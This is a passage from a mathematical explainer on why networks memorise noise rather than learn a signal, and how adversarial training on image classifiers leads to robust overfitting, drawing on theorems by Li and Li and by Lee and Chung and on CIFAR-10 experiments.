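| 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 8,200 | 1,200 | Signal, from 0.02 to at most 0.024 |

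The last column shows that the slower response never catches up. Once the faster one has given the examples large margins, the loss is nearly flat and both stop growing. At a margin of 5, each step is about 75 times smaller than at the start. As long as all examples have similar margins, the noise can't catch up even over a very long run. The steepness s then multiplies both growth rates equally, so 1/A and 1/B fall in a fixed proportion. At α = 10, 1/B falls by 0.05 whenever 1/A falls by 1. Since 1/A starts at 10 and can't drop below zero, 1/B can fall by at most 0.5, from 10 to 9.5. B therefore stays below 0.106 however long training continues, and V_i stays near 0.001.

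At α = 2 the network instead fits its training examples through their noise, and the signal response gets stuck at about 0.024. Its cube, 0.000014, is far smaller than the typical V_new of a network that has memorised 20 examples, so accuracy on new data is close to 50%. The signal is present in every training example, and the network would learn it if the loss took longer to flatten out.

The outcome is less predictable near n·SNR³ = 1 because the initial responses are random. A neuron that starts with twice the usual alignment needs only half as many steps.

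### The threshold for powers above 2

Cao and colleagues prove that this comparison decides the outcome for a whole network with activation max(z, 0)^q and q > 2. Their result has two halves:

- If n·SNR^q is at least of constant order, up to logarithmic factors, the network learns the signal. Its largest signal coefficient reaches constant size, and its noise coefficients stay at about the scale of the initial responses to noise, σ₀σ√d.
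- If n·SNR^q is below constant order by similar factors, the network memorises the noise. For every training example, some noise coefficient reaches constant size, while the signal coefficients stay at about their initial scale, σ₀α.

Training reaches any chosen small loss ε in both cases. The loss on new data is at most 6ε + exp(−n²) in the first case but stays at a constant level in the second. The theorems do not cover a narrow band between the two conditions.

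In the first stage of the proof, the loss is still steep on all examples, so the growth of the coefficients depends only on the patches and the initial weights. The signal coefficient reaches constant size after a number of steps proportional to 1/(σ₀^(q−2)·α^q), and a noise coefficient does so after a number proportional to n/(σ₀^(q−2)·(σ√d)^q). The second number divided by the first is again n·SNR^q. In the second stage, Cao and colleagues bound the sum of the training losses over the remaining steps. This limits how much more the slower coefficients can grow, much as the steepness s did in the single-neuron calculation.

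The proof requires restrictive assumptions, including an enormous dimension, noise exactly orthogonal to the signal, correct labels, and initial weights within a certain range. If the weights are too large, the network's outputs are not negligible before training. If they are too small, a neuron's initial response to a noise patch can be weaker than the leakage from other examples, and the proof's separate analysis of each noise patch no longer works.

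If we ignore constants and logarithms, the threshold gives a rough estimate of how much data a network needs to learn a weak signal. For q = 3 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, it needs about 1,000 examples. Doubling the ratio to 0.2 cuts this to about 125. For q = 4 and a ratio of 0.1, it needs about 10,000 examples, because a higher power shrinks a weak initial signal more.

Li and Li chose simulation settings under which ordinary training should learn the signal rather than memorise the noise. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and 20 training examples, n·SNR³ is 20, as in the first row of the table above. A weak signal therefore would not explain any substantial memorisation in that simulation.

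### The threshold for ordinary ReLU

Whether a network learns mostly signal or mostly noise depends on the power to which its activation function raises positive inputs. For ReLU, max(z, 0), the slope is 1 for every positive input, so better alignment does not make an active neuron learn faster. As a result, neither signal nor noise comes to dominate, and a ReLU network learns both together.

Kou and colleagues show that the ratio of a neuron's signal coefficient to the sum of its positive noise coefficients stays at about SNR² throughout training. By the time the network fits its training data, each neuron has on the order of n positive noise coefficients, typically of constant size, so its signal coefficient is about n·SNR². The theorem requires d to be larger than n·‖μ‖²/σ², where ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal patch, called α above. This is the same as requiring n·SNR² to be below 1,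 so in every case the theorem covers, the network has a smaller coefficient for the signal than for the noise of a typical training example.

Such a network can still classify new examples almost perfectly, because new noise gets a much weaker response than memorised noise. A neuron that has stored about n noise patches with coefficients near 1 responds to fresh noise with a typical size of √(n/d). The signal prevails on new data if

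n·SNR² > √(n/d)

Squaring both sides and writing out SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d) turns this into

n·‖μ‖⁴ > σ⁴·d

Up to a constant factor, this is the threshold that Kou and colleagues prove. Above it, the test error is at most

p + exp(−n·‖μ‖⁴/(C·σ⁴·d))

where p is the fraction of flipped labels and C is a constant. Below it, the test error is at least p + 0.1. The training loss gets close to zero on both sides of the threshold.

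For example, take d = 10,000, n = 100, σ = 1 and a signal of length 5, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05. Ignoring constants, the network responds with about 1 to a memorised noise patch, 0.25 to the signal and 0.1 to fresh noise. Although it responds most strongly to memorised noise, its response to the signal is two and a half times its response to fresh noise, so it gets the true label wrong for fewer than 1% of new examples. With a signal of length 2, the network still learns some of the signal, but responds to it with only 0.04, less than to fresh noise, and gets about a third of the true labels wrong.

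The result depends heavily on the activation function. For the signal of length 5, n·SNR³ is only 0.0125, so with q = 3 the same data would lie deep in the memorising range. In the cubic network, noise that starts ahead keeps the signal from growing, whereas the ReLU network learns a little more of the signal at every step, from nearly all the examples. These comparisons are rough because a dimension of 10,000 is too small for either proof to apply to 100 examples.

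The ReLU result holds under milder conditions than the one for higher powers. The dimension has to exceed n² by a logarithmic factor, rather than exceed a high power of both n and the number of neurons. The noise can overlap, and a small fraction of the labels can be wrong. The theorem also requires a signal longer than σ by a logarithmic factor, small initial weights and a small learning rate.

Kou and colleagues also ran a simulation with 20 training examples, a tenth of the labels flipped, and 10 filters. They varied the dimension from 100 to 1,100 and the signal length from 1 to 11. Training loss fell below 0.01 in every setting, but test error varied widely. For a signal of length 5 at d = 100, test error reached 0.1, the lowest possible value with these labels. This setting lies outside the theorem's conditions, because n·‖μ‖²/σ² is 500 and d is only 100. This suggests the conditions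 are stricter than they need to be, though one setting is weak evidence.

The same kind of analysis extends to data in which no single direction carries the label. In *XOR* data, one class carries a signal u or −u and the other carries v or −v. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (2023) shows that neurons for the first class grow along u if their initial alignment with u is positive and along −u if it is negative, while their alignment with v stays near its initial value. A measure like U would be misleading here because the positive and negative alignments would largely cancel, so an experimenter would have to add them up separately.

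### Does a large V_i mean poor generalisation?

The ReLU results suggest that V_i is an unreliable sign of failure, because a network can memorise every training example and still have the lowest possible test error. Anyone who ranked networks by V_i alone would therefore reject some of the best ones.

The objection is correct about clean accuracy. With correct labels, the network misclassifies a new example when V_new is below −α^q·U, so predicting test error requires comparing the signal part, α^q·U, with the spread of V on fresh noise rather than with V_i. The following table illustrates this with the neuron that stores all 20 training patches. Its V_i are of the order of 1 in every row, and only the signal part and the dimension change.

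| Signal part α³·U | Error on new examples, d = 100 | Error on new examples, d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3% | Practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 15% | Practically 0 |
| 0.01 | 32% | Practically 0 |
| 0.001 | 41% | 1.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

A signal part a thousand times smaller than V_i is enough for nearly perfect clean accuracy at d = 10,000 but is almost useless at d = 100. This difference isn't visible in V_i, but experimenters using artificial data can measure it directly by computing V_new for a few thousand new noise patches.

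A large V_i still matters, because it means that high training accuracy is not evidence that the network has learned the true feature, and that the training margins overstate the margins on new data. In the third row of the table, the training margins are near 1, but the signal contributes only 0.01 of that. An attacker who weakens the signal or changes the background slightly therefore has far less to overcome on a new example than on a training example. Clean test accuracy does not reveal this weakness, because a network with a large V_i and a small but sufficient signal part can score as well as one that has learned the signal thoroughly.

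## How adversarial training can shift learning from signal to noise

Li and Li prove that adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, can cause it to memorise noise. Their theorem concerns data with a strong signal, from which ordinary training would learn the signal and hardly any noise. Under adversarial training, the network also learns the signal, but then memorises the noise in every training example. It classifies almost all new inputs correctly when they are clean, but gets at least about half of them wrong when they are attacked.

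### The margin under attack

The training attack in this model can change only the signal patch, and only along w*. It can replace αy·w* with k·y·w*, for any k between α − δ and α + δ, and the margin becomes k^q·U + V_i. If U is positive, the margin is lowest at k = α − δ:

(α − δ)^q·U + V_i = α^q·(1 − δ/α)^q·U + V_i

The attack multiplies the signal part by (1 − δ/α)^q and leaves V_i unchanged. If U is negative, as it may be in an untrained network, the attacker does more damage by enlarging the signal to α + δ.

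Because of the power q, the signal part shrinks much faster than the signal itself. At α = 10, the single neuron with alignment 0.12 responds to a clean signal patch with 1.2, so its signal part is 1.728. If δ/α is 0.5, the response halves to 0.6 and the signal part falls to an eighth, 0.216. If δ/α is 0.95, the response falls to 0.06 and the signal part to about 0.0002.

Suppose the network also contains the earlier neuron that stores the noise of all 20 training examples at d = 100. Its V_i is about 1 for each example, and its V_new has a typical size of 0.09.

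| δ/α | Signal part under attack | Margin of a training example with V_i = 1 | Error on new attacked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.728 | 2.728 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.216 | 1.216 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 0.014 | 1.014 | 30% |
| 0.95 | 0.0002 | 1.0002 | 45% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |

The network classifies the training example correctly under every attack in the table because the attack can't change V_i. A new example lacks this protection because the sign of V_new is random. At δ/α = 0.5 the signal part still determines the classification in most cases, but at 0.95 the sign of V_new determines it in nearly all of them.

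### Two slopes instead of one

The attack also changes what the network learns at the next step. Let M_i be the clean margin of training example i and M′_i its margin under attack. Let s(z) = 1/(1 + e^z) be the steepness of the logistic loss at margin z. For q = 3, Li and Li differentiate the loss and project the gradient onto w* and onto a noise patch. One training step then changes neuron r's alignment with the signal, u_r = ⟨w_r, w*⟩, and its response to a noise patch of example i, v = y_i·⟨w_r, X_i[j]⟩, as follows:

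u_r rises by 3η · u_r² · (1/N) Σ_i [(1 − λ)·α³·s(M_i) + λ·(α − δ)³·s(M′_i)]

v rises by about (3η·σ²d/N) · v² · [(1 − λ)·s(M_i) + λ·s(M′_i)]

Both lines omit the factor of ½ in the network, and the second also omits the overlap between noise patches. Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight of the attacked examples in the loss.

The attack shrinks the signal patch, so the attacked examples' term in the first bracket is multiplied by (α − δ)³. It leaves the noise patches intact, so these examples count in full in the second bracket.

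With λ = 0.9, α = 10 and δ = 9.5, the clean term in the first bracket has a factor of 0.1 × 10³ = 100, and the attacked term has a factor of 0.9 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.11. While all the slopes are near ½, the clean examples provide 99.9% of the push towards the signal, although they make up a tenth of the loss. In the second bracket, the factors are 0.1 for the clean term and 0.9 for the attacked term, so the attacked examples provide 90% of the push towards the noise.

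Now suppose the network has learned the signal and its signal part has reached 5. The slope on clean examples has dropped to 0.007. Under attack, the signal part is 5 × 0.05³ = 0.0006, so the slope on attacked examples is still ½. The push towards the signal has fallen to about 1.5% of its starting value (apart from the factor u_r²), but the bracket for the noise has only fallen from 0.5 to 0.45. The noise responses therefore keep growing until V_i is large enough to flatten the loss on attacked examples.

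In the cat photograph, the attacker has made the whiskers almost invisible and left the leaves behind the cat unchanged. The photograph is still labelled "cat" with full certainty, and only the leaves remain to justify that label. There is some evidence that such labels matter in real networks too. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) attributes robust overfitting to excessive memorisation of one-hot labels, which put all the probability on a single class.

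In ordinary training, as in Cao and colleagues' network, the same slope multiplies both the signal and noise terms, so the network learns little more noise once the signal has raised the margin. The table compares ordinary and adversarial training using the single-neuron calculation, with the same settings and simplifications as before and α = 10.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, λ = 0.9, δ/α = 0.95 |
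|---|---|---|
| Steps until the signal response reaches 1 | 60 | 600 |
| Noise response at that point | 0.105 | 0.18 |
| Steps until the noise response reaches 1 | Never | About 1,250 |

The signal takes ten times as long to grow under adversarial training because nearly all of its growth comes from the clean term, which makes up only a tenth of the loss. Without the clean term (λ = 1), and with δ/α = 0.95, the signal would grow 8,000 times more slowly than in ordinary training. The noise would reach constant size first and flatten the loss, so the signal would stay near its initial size and the network would do poorly on clean test inputs as well.

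The theorem excludes λ = 1, so it does not cover plain adversarial training, which still gave high clean test accuracy in the experiments of Rice and colleagues. In the theorem, good clean accuracy depends on having clean examples in the loss, so the accuracy in those experiments must have another explanation. Most likely, the attack on real photographs leaves much more of the signal intact than the attack in the theorem does.

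### The three phases

Li and Li divide training into three phases according to which part of the weights is changing most.

In the first phase, the signal grows. With initial weights of scale σ₀, this takes as many steps as in ordinary training, up to constant factors:

T₀ ~ 1/(η·α³·σ₀)

By then, the leading alignment with w* is of order 1/α, so the response to a clean signal patch is of constant size.

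In the second phase, signal learning stalls because the clean slope has faded and the attacked examples contribute only through the tiny factor (α − δ)³. Li and Li bound all further growth of the alignment by this factor times the sum of the attacked examples' slopes over the remaining steps. That sum stays limited because V_i eventually flattens these slopes too.

In the third phase, the noise catches up. Noise responses have been growing since the first step, but more slowly, and they reach constant size only after

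T₁ ~ N/(η·σ₀·σ³·d^(3/2))

steps. Dividing the two times gives

T₁/T₀ ~ N·α³/(σ³·d^(3/2)) = N·(α/(σ√d))³ = N·SNR³

In ordinary training, if this number is large, the noise never catches up with the signal. Under this attack, the noise eventually does catch up, and the number only determines how long that takes.

These order-of-magnitude estimates treat 1 − λ as a constant. In the example above, N·SNR³ is 20, but learning the noise takes only about twice as many steps as learning the signal, because λ = 0.9 slows signal learning by a factor of ten. A closer estimate of this ratio is (1 − λ)·N·SNR³. If λ were 0.99, the ratio would be 0.2, and the network would learn the noise first.

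The proof also has to show that training doesn't get stuck and that neither response grows without limit. Li and Li prove that after T₁ the length of the gradient is at least a constant times the loss, up to logarithmic factors. Gradient descent therefore can't settle where the loss is high, and the loss falls at least as fast as 1/(η·(t − T₁)). They bound the responses by induction. They assume that up to some step every alignment with w* is at most of order 1/α and every noise response is at most of constant order, then use the falling loss to show that both bounds still hold at the next step.

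### The end point

The main theorem (Theorem 5.9) describes the network after a number of steps that is polynomial in d. It assumes that the signal strength α grows as a power of d and the noise scale σ shrinks as a power of d, in such a way that the signal-to-noise ratio grows. The number of neurons is of the same order as the number of training examples, λ is below 1, and the radius is

δ = α·(1 − 1/(√d·polylog(d)))

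where polylog(d) stands for a power of log d. With high probability, the following then holds:

- The network partially learns the true feature, with U of order α^(−q).
- It memorises every training example, with each V_i of constant order.
- Its clean test error and its robust training error both approach zero as d grows.
- Its robust test error is at least ½, minus a term that approaches zero.

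Li and Li call this combination "clean generalization and robust overfitting", or CGRO for short.

Both test errors follow from the margin formulas. On a new clean example, the signal part α^q·U is of constant order and V_new is close to zero, so the signal determines the prediction. For the robust error, Li and Li consider only the attack that shrinks the signal patch. They show that, with high probability, the remaining signal part is smaller in magnitude than V_new, which has the wrong sign half of the time.

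The unusual formula for δ reflects this comparison. A neuron that has memorised one noise patch has a response of about 1/√d to fresh noise. Its response to the attacked signal patch is of order 1 − δ/α, which the formula sets to 1/√d divided by a power of log d, slightly less than the response to fresh noise. A fixed ratio such as δ/α = 0.95 wouldn't work for large d. In the earlier example with the neuron that stores 20 patches, this ratio gives an error of 45% on new attacked examples at d = 100, but only 9% at d = 10,000.

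For example, if d = 10,000, α = 100, σ = 0.1 and there are 20 training examples, then, ignoring constants and logarithms, a noise patch has a length of 10, the signal-to-noise ratio is 10, and the radius is 99. N·SNR³ is 20,000, so memorising the noise takes about 20,000 times as long as learning the signal. If training stopped after 100 T₀, the network would have memorised hardly any of the noise.

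### The simulation

Li and Li also tested the theorem in their simulation with d = 100, α = 10 and 20 training examples. They set λ to 0.9 and trained for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. By the single-neuron estimate, the signal and noise responses both reach constant size within a few dozen steps, so 100 steps are enough for all three phases. Their plotted curves of U and V_i go through the phases in the predicted order.

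| | Training examples | New examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 100% | 98.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 100% | 17.5% |

This looks like the pattern in the theorem, but the attack radius δ complicates the comparison. The simulation sets δ = α = 10. Li and Li call these settings feasible under their assumption, but the assumption requires δ to be slightly below α. At δ = α, an attacker can erase the signal patch completely. Two inputs with the same noise but opposite labels then become identical, so any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. No network could therefore have a robust accuracy above 50% on new examples in this simulation. If δ were just below α, a network that used only the signal would still get every attacked example right.

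The score of 17.5% is therefore informative mainly because it is so far below 50%. An attack confined to the signal patch could at most remove the signal. The output would then depend on V_new, and accuracy would be about 50%. The two test percentages together imply a test set of more than 100 examples, which is too many for chance to explain the difference. The attack used for testing probably changed the noise patches too, which the training attack never did, but Li and Li describe it only as a standard PGD attack. If it did change the noise patches, the perfect score on attacked training examples is somewhat surprising, and a stronger attack might lower it.

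### A radius that almost erases the signal

The theorem depends heavily on its large radius. This is easiest to see for λ = 1, where the network trains only on attacked examples. As long as U is positive, adversarial training in this model is then the same as ordinary training on data with a signal of length α − δ. The threshold for ordinary training applies with this shorter signal, so the outcome depends on

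N·((α − δ)/(σ√d))³

With 20 examples and a clean signal-to-noise ratio of 1, this number is 0.0025 at δ/α = 0.95 and 2.5 at δ/α = 0.5. It equals 1 at about δ/α = 0.63.

Including clean examples in the loss shifts the balance further towards the signal. With λ = 0.9 and δ/α = 0.5, the signal response in the single-neuron calculation always grows at least 2.5 times as fast as the noise response. The noise response can then rise from 0.1 to at most 0.17, however long training continues, and V_i stays below 0.005. The signal response keeps growing until even the attacked examples have large margins. Reducing only the radius therefore gives the opposite of the theorem's result, because the network would resist the same attack on new examples.

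Lee and Chung (2026) prove a similar conclusion in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. They keep the training attack on the signal patch but assume a radius too small to erase the signal. If every training example carries a signal that the network can represent, all noise responses stay at about their initial size and the robust test error approaches zero.

The same comparison shows that the theorem's assumption is too broad. For example, it allows α to grow as d^0.9 and σ to shrink as d^(−0.9). Ignoring logarithms, the attacked signal then has a length of about d^0.4 and a noise patch about d^(−0.4). The signal is still much stronger than the noise, so the network should learn it without needing to memorise. One step of the proof rules this case out because it requires (α − δ)³ to be much smaller than σ²d.

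Memorising noise raises robust accuracy on the training examples, but it isn't what makes robust test accuracy low. In the running example with δ/α = 0.95, the network already gets close to half of the attacked new examples wrong just after the first phase, before it has memorised much. Its random initial weights produce a V_new of about 0.012 in size, while the attacked signal part is about 0.0002. The network does about equally badly after memorising the training set, at least against an attack on the signal patch.

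This doesn't match the experiments of Rice and colleagues very well. In those experiments, robust test accuracy rose and then fell, and stopping early helped. The running example has no such peak, and stopping early would gain almost nothing. The theorem explains how a gap between training and test accuracy can arise, but not the later fall in robust test accuracy.

The large radius may still be realistic for some features. A faint texture that changes each pixel by slightly more than 8/255 would roughly correspond to w* in the theorem, but the outline of a cat would not. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people can still classify about 90% of attacked images, which suggests that the usual attacks leave most of the visible signal in place.

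### An attack that never touches the noise

The other questionable premise is that the training attack does not perturb the noise patches. This does not weaken the result on robust test error, because the theorem gives a lower bound on that error and an attacker with more freedom can only increase it.

Lee and Chung use the same restriction and defend it on similar grounds. They study adversarial distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of another, robust network. They argue that if training fails even in this idealised setting, the cause must be what the network is asked to learn, because the noise is undisturbed.

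The restriction matters a great deal for the robust training error. Li and Li define this error against every change within the radius, but the loss that their proof drives to zero covers only changes to the signal patch. An attack on the noise patches would easily overcome the memorisation. In the example with d = 10,000 and noise patches of length 10, a neuron that has memorised one patch has a weight vector of length 0.1. Moving the patch a distance of 10 in the direction opposite to this vector lowers the neuron's response from 1 to 0. The attacker can move it up to 99, which lowers the response to −8.9, and the cube of that is about −700. The signal part and the original V_i are of the order of 1, so the network would misclassify the example.

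The same applies throughout the theorem's range. The theorem assumes that the signal patch is longer than a noise patch and that the radius is almost as long as the signal patch, so the attacker can always reverse the noise as well. The memorisation is robust only against an attacker who doesn't do this, whereas the PGD attack in ordinary adversarial training can change every pixel.

The mechanism might still work under an unrestricted attack if the signal were weaker than the noise. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 1 and α = 30, so a noise patch has a length of 100 and the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.3. With 1,000 training examples, N·SNR³ is 27, and ordinary training would still learn the signal. An attack of radius 28.5 would remove 95% of the signal, but it would lower a neuron's response to its memorised patch only from 1 to about 0.7, provided each neuron memorises only one patch. Memorised noise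 would then be harder to erase than the true feature, and adversarial training could favour it. This is arguably closer to real photographs, where a background contains far more variation than an attack of 8/255 can remove. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires the signal to be stronger than the noise.

An unrestricted training attack doesn't always lead to a large robust test error. Wang and colleagues study a different model, where signal and noise overlap in the same coordinates, and let the attack change the whole input. They prove that for a moderate attack radius, the network fits all its attacked training examples, including those with wrong labels, and still has a robust test error close to the proportion of wrong labels.

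## What decides whether adversarial training memorises

The attack in Li and Li's theorem removes almost the whole signal, so the network memorises noise. Under Lee and Chung's weaker attack, the network doesn't memorise noise as long as every training example contains a signal it can learn. If even a few examples lack such a signal, the network does memorise noise, and this does more damage than in Li and Li's model.

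### A radius that leaves the signal standing

Lee and Chung use the same patch data, cubic network and signal-patch attack as Li and Li, but they drop the clean examples from the loss, so their results apply to plain adversarial training (λ = 1). They measure the radius δ in the ℓ∞ norm and put the signal in a single coordinate of its patch, so the training attack shrinks the signal from α to α − δ. The radius has to satisfy

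C·σ·m·√P·log(T·d·N·P/p) ≤ δ < (1/C)·min(α, 1/(m·σ₀·d))

Here m is the number of neurons, P the number of patches, T the number of training steps, σ₀ the scale of the initial weights, p the probability with which the result may fail, and C an unspecified large constant.

The most important condition is δ < α/C. If C were 10, the attack would leave at least 90% of the signal, and so at least 73% of the signal part of the margin, since 0.9³ = 0.73. At d = 10,000, Li and Li's radius leaves less than 1% of the signal, and so less than a millionth of the signal part. The two theorems are compatible because they describe different attacks, and neither covers the wide range of radii in between.

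For that range, the earlier single-neuron estimate is still a rough guide. It predicts that the network learns the signal first if N·((α − δ)/(σ√d))³ is well above 1. Lee and Chung's conditions guarantee that this quantity is large, because they require a small radius and an α at least of order σ√d/N^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. The second requirement means that N·SNR³ must be large, so the signal can be weaker than the noise if there are enough examples.

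Under these conditions, the signal response grows first and the noise response stays smaller, as in ordinary training on a strong signal. In the single-neuron calculation with d = 100, α = 10, σ = 1, 20 examples and δ = 1, the signal response takes about 82 steps to reach 1, compared with 60 without an attack. The noise response rises from 0.1 to at most 0.107, however long training continues.

Lee and Chung's guarantee of a vanishing robust test error holds against a stronger attacker than the one in training. At test time, the attacker may change every coordinate of every patch by up to δ. Training never erases the random initial weights, so an attacker who follows the sign of each weight can move an untrained neuron's response by about 0.8·δ·σ₀·d. The initial weights must be small enough to keep this shift below the signal response, which is why the radius condition contains the limit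 1/(m·σ₀·d).

The guarantee also depends on the signal being in a single coordinate. If a signal of length 100 were spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, each coordinate would equal 1, and an ℓ∞ attacker with δ = 1 could erase the signal. Features in photographs usually cover many pixels, so the theorem's ratio δ/α has no direct equivalent for an attack of size 8/255.

### Examples without a learnable signal

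Lee and Chung then add a second feature v, orthogonal to w*. A few training examples, which they call unlearnable, carry αy·v in their signal patch instead of αy·w*. The feature v indicates the label just as clearly as w* does, but the network can't use it because Lee and Chung keep every weight vector orthogonal to v throughout training. This is a crude way to represent a network that is too small to learn some features.

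For an unlearnable example, the signal patch contributes nothing to the output, so the margin formula reduces to

y·f(X) = V_i

This margin doesn't improve, however well the network learns w*. When the learnable examples already have large margins and nearly flat losses, the loss on the unlearnable example still has a slope of about ½. That example's noise response keeps growing until V_i is large enough to flatten the loss, which takes about 1,200 steps in the numerical example above.

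Lee and Chung's Theorem 4.7 shows that a few unlearnable examples are enough to cause memorisation. Their number only has to lie between a constant and a small multiple of log d, so they can be a vanishing share of a large training set. The network learns w* but also memorises a noise patch from at least one of them. Its robust test error is then at least ½ minus a term that approaches zero, even though the test examples are all learnable.

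An experimenter who looks only at the average V_i could easily miss this kind of memorisation. If five examples out of 10,000 have V_i = 1 and the rest have V_i near zero, the average is about 0.0005, and the problem is visible only in the largest values.

The training attack doesn't cause the network to memorise these examples. It shrinks v, but the network can't respond to v anyway, so ordinary training would memorise the same examples. In Li and Li's theorem, by contrast, the attack removes the signal that the network would otherwise use. Lee and Chung's theorem therefore explains robust overfitting in real networks only if adversarial training leaves some images without a usable signal, which experiments would have to test.

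### Memorised noise as a target

On clean data, memorised noise does little harm in high dimensions, because a neuron that has memorised a patch ξ responds to fresh noise with only about 1/√d. But an attacker doesn't have to rely on chance. Take the neuron w = ξ/‖ξ‖², which responds to ξ with 1. The most damaging change within an ℓ∞ radius δ moves every coordinate of a noise patch by δ, in the direction given by the sign of the corresponding weight. This changes the response by

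δ·Σ_k |w_k| = δ·Σ_k |ξ_k|/‖ξ‖² ≈ δ·(0.8·σ·d)/(σ²·d) = 0.8·δ/σ

because a Gaussian number with standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of about 0.8σ. The dimension cancels. A higher dimension makes the neuron less sensitive to fresh noise but no less sensitive to this attack.

The table shows what this does to a new example with d = 10,000, σ = 1 and α = 100. The network's signal part is 5 on clean inputs, and the attacker also shrinks the signal by δ. The response to fresh noise is about 0.01, which is small enough to ignore.

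| δ/σ | Change in the memorising neuron's response | Margin with the memorising neuron | Margin without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 2.4 | −9.2 | 4.6 |

At δ/σ = 3, the attack removes only 3% of the signal. This would barely affect a network without memorised noise, but the network that has memorised a single patch misclassifies the example.

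Lee and Chung's proof uses a simpler attack, which adds a scaled copy of the memorised patch to every noise patch of the new example, with the sign that works against the label. The largest of 10,000 noise coordinates is typically about 4σ, so the copy must be multiplied by δ/(4σ) to fit within the radius. It then moves the response by about 0.25·δ/σ, a third of what the best attack achieves. This is enough if δ is sufficiently larger than σ, which the lower limit in the radius condition ensures.

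This mechanism explains the late fall in robust test accuracy that Rice and colleagues observed, which Li and Li's theorem does not explain. In Lee and Chung's model, the network learns the signal first and should then resist attacks on new examples. Much later, it memorises the unlearnable examples, and attackers can exploit what it memorised. The delay is again proportional to N·SNR³, and stopping training during it would preserve the robustness.

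The same thing may not happen in exactly this form with photographs. The first row of the table is probably closer to real images, whose backgrounds vary by much more than 8/255. At δ/σ = 0.1, the attack on one memorised patch has almost no effect, at least in a cubic network.

The other reason is that the training attack, unlike the test attack, never touches the noise patches, so training can't correct the weakness that the test attack exploits. In ordinary adversarial training, PGD could add the same harmful pattern to the learnable training images. The network would misclassify them, and later gradient steps would weaken the memorised response or strengthen the signal.

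They tested the theory in a simulation with d = 100, 200 training examples, four patches, α = 5, σ = 0.4 and δ = 0.5. As the share of unlearnable examples grew, robust training accuracy reached 100% while robust test accuracy fell sharply. The attack calculation fits this result. Here 0.8·δ/σ is 1, so an attacker could move a neuron that has fully memorised one patch by 1 on each of the three noise patches, which in total is enough to cancel a signal part of 3.

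However, the simulation doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. With 80 neurons and σ₀ = 0.01, the radius would have to be at least 64 and also below 0.0125, which is impossible, and this assumes that C and the logarithm are both only 1. The agreement suggests that the mechanism also works far outside the conditions covered by the proof.

### Images that no network of a given size learns

To look for unlearnable examples in real data, Lee and Chung trained 60 models of each of four architectures on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random seeds each. Two of the methods were PGD adversarial training and TRADES, a variant that balances clean accuracy against robustness. The other four used adversarial distillation, each with a different robust network as the teacher.

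Lee and Chung took each model at its peak robust test accuracy, before the late decline, and attacked all 50,000 training images. They call an image unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 models got it wrong, and learnable if all 60 got it right.

| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Share of the training set | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 (small) | 8,979 | 18.0% | 19,385 |
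| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3.4% | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 (largest) | 1,559 | 3.1% | 16,397 |

Since the larger networks classify most of the smaller ones' unlearnable images correctly, Lee and Chung conclude that the smaller networks can't represent the necessary features, and that the images aren't simply corrupt or mislabelled. The last row may be wrong, because the paper reports the same two counts for this architecture on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. One of the two entries is probably a copying error. The WideResNet-28-10 figures support the same conclusion without that row.

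A more serious problem is that these are training images, so a large network may already have memorised some of them by the time its robust test accuracy peaks, and they would then count as learned. The number of images that all 60 models get right also doesn't grow with network size, although one might expect it to if larger networks simply learned more robust features. The decline in unlearnable images could therefore reflect better features, faster memorisation or both.

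The perturbation radius matters as much as the architecture. Lee and Chung repeated the count for ResNet-18 at several radii, each time using the same radius for training and testing.

| ℓ∞ radius | Images that all 60 models got wrong |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 |
| 4/255 | 642 |
| 6/255 | 2,518 |
| 8/255 | 5,217 |
| 10/255 | 7,865 |

In the theorem, the radius and the presence of unlearnable examples are separate conditions. The experiment shows that they are linked in practice, since a stronger attack makes learnable images unlearnable. This also brings the theorem closer to Li and Li's explanation. An attack of 8/255 may leave plenty of signal in most photographs but remove nearly everything a small network can use from about a tenth of them.

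To test whether these images cause robust overfitting, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the images in learnable CIFAR-10 training sets with unlearnable ones. As the share of unlearnable images rose, a ResNet-18 under PGD adversarial training lost more robust test accuracy, and the gap to its robust training accuracy widened. Having fewer useful images could explain part of the loss, but not why another ResNet-18, trained on the same images with an uncertain teacher, kept a stable robust test accuracy even at 20%.

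A test with random labels gives more direct evidence of memorisation. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the unlearnable images and left the rest correct. The network still reached almost 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled images, measured against their new labels, and its robust test accuracy followed nearly the same curve as with correct labels. When they instead shuffled the labels of an equal number of learnable images, test performance fell considerably. The network evidently learned almost nothing from the correct labels of the unlearnable images that helped with new images, as one would expect if it fitted the unlearnable images through their noise.

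Lee and Chung also followed individual test images from the peak to the end of training. Under PGD adversarial training, 10.2% of the test images were robust at the peak but not at the end, and only 3.3% changed in the opposite direction. The final network still classified more than 95% of the images that lost robustness correctly when they were not attacked, so it had kept enough of the signal for clean images. This fits the idea of memorised noise as a target, although any other cause of smaller robust margins would give the same result.

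### Uncertain teachers

Adversarial distillation offers a way to stop the memorisation without removing any images. The student network trains on attacked images, but its goal is to match the teacher's probabilities instead of the fixed label. Let q be the probability that the teacher gives to the correct label, and let M be the student's margin on the attacked example. With the logistic loss, the push on the margin is

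q − 1/(1 + e^(−M))

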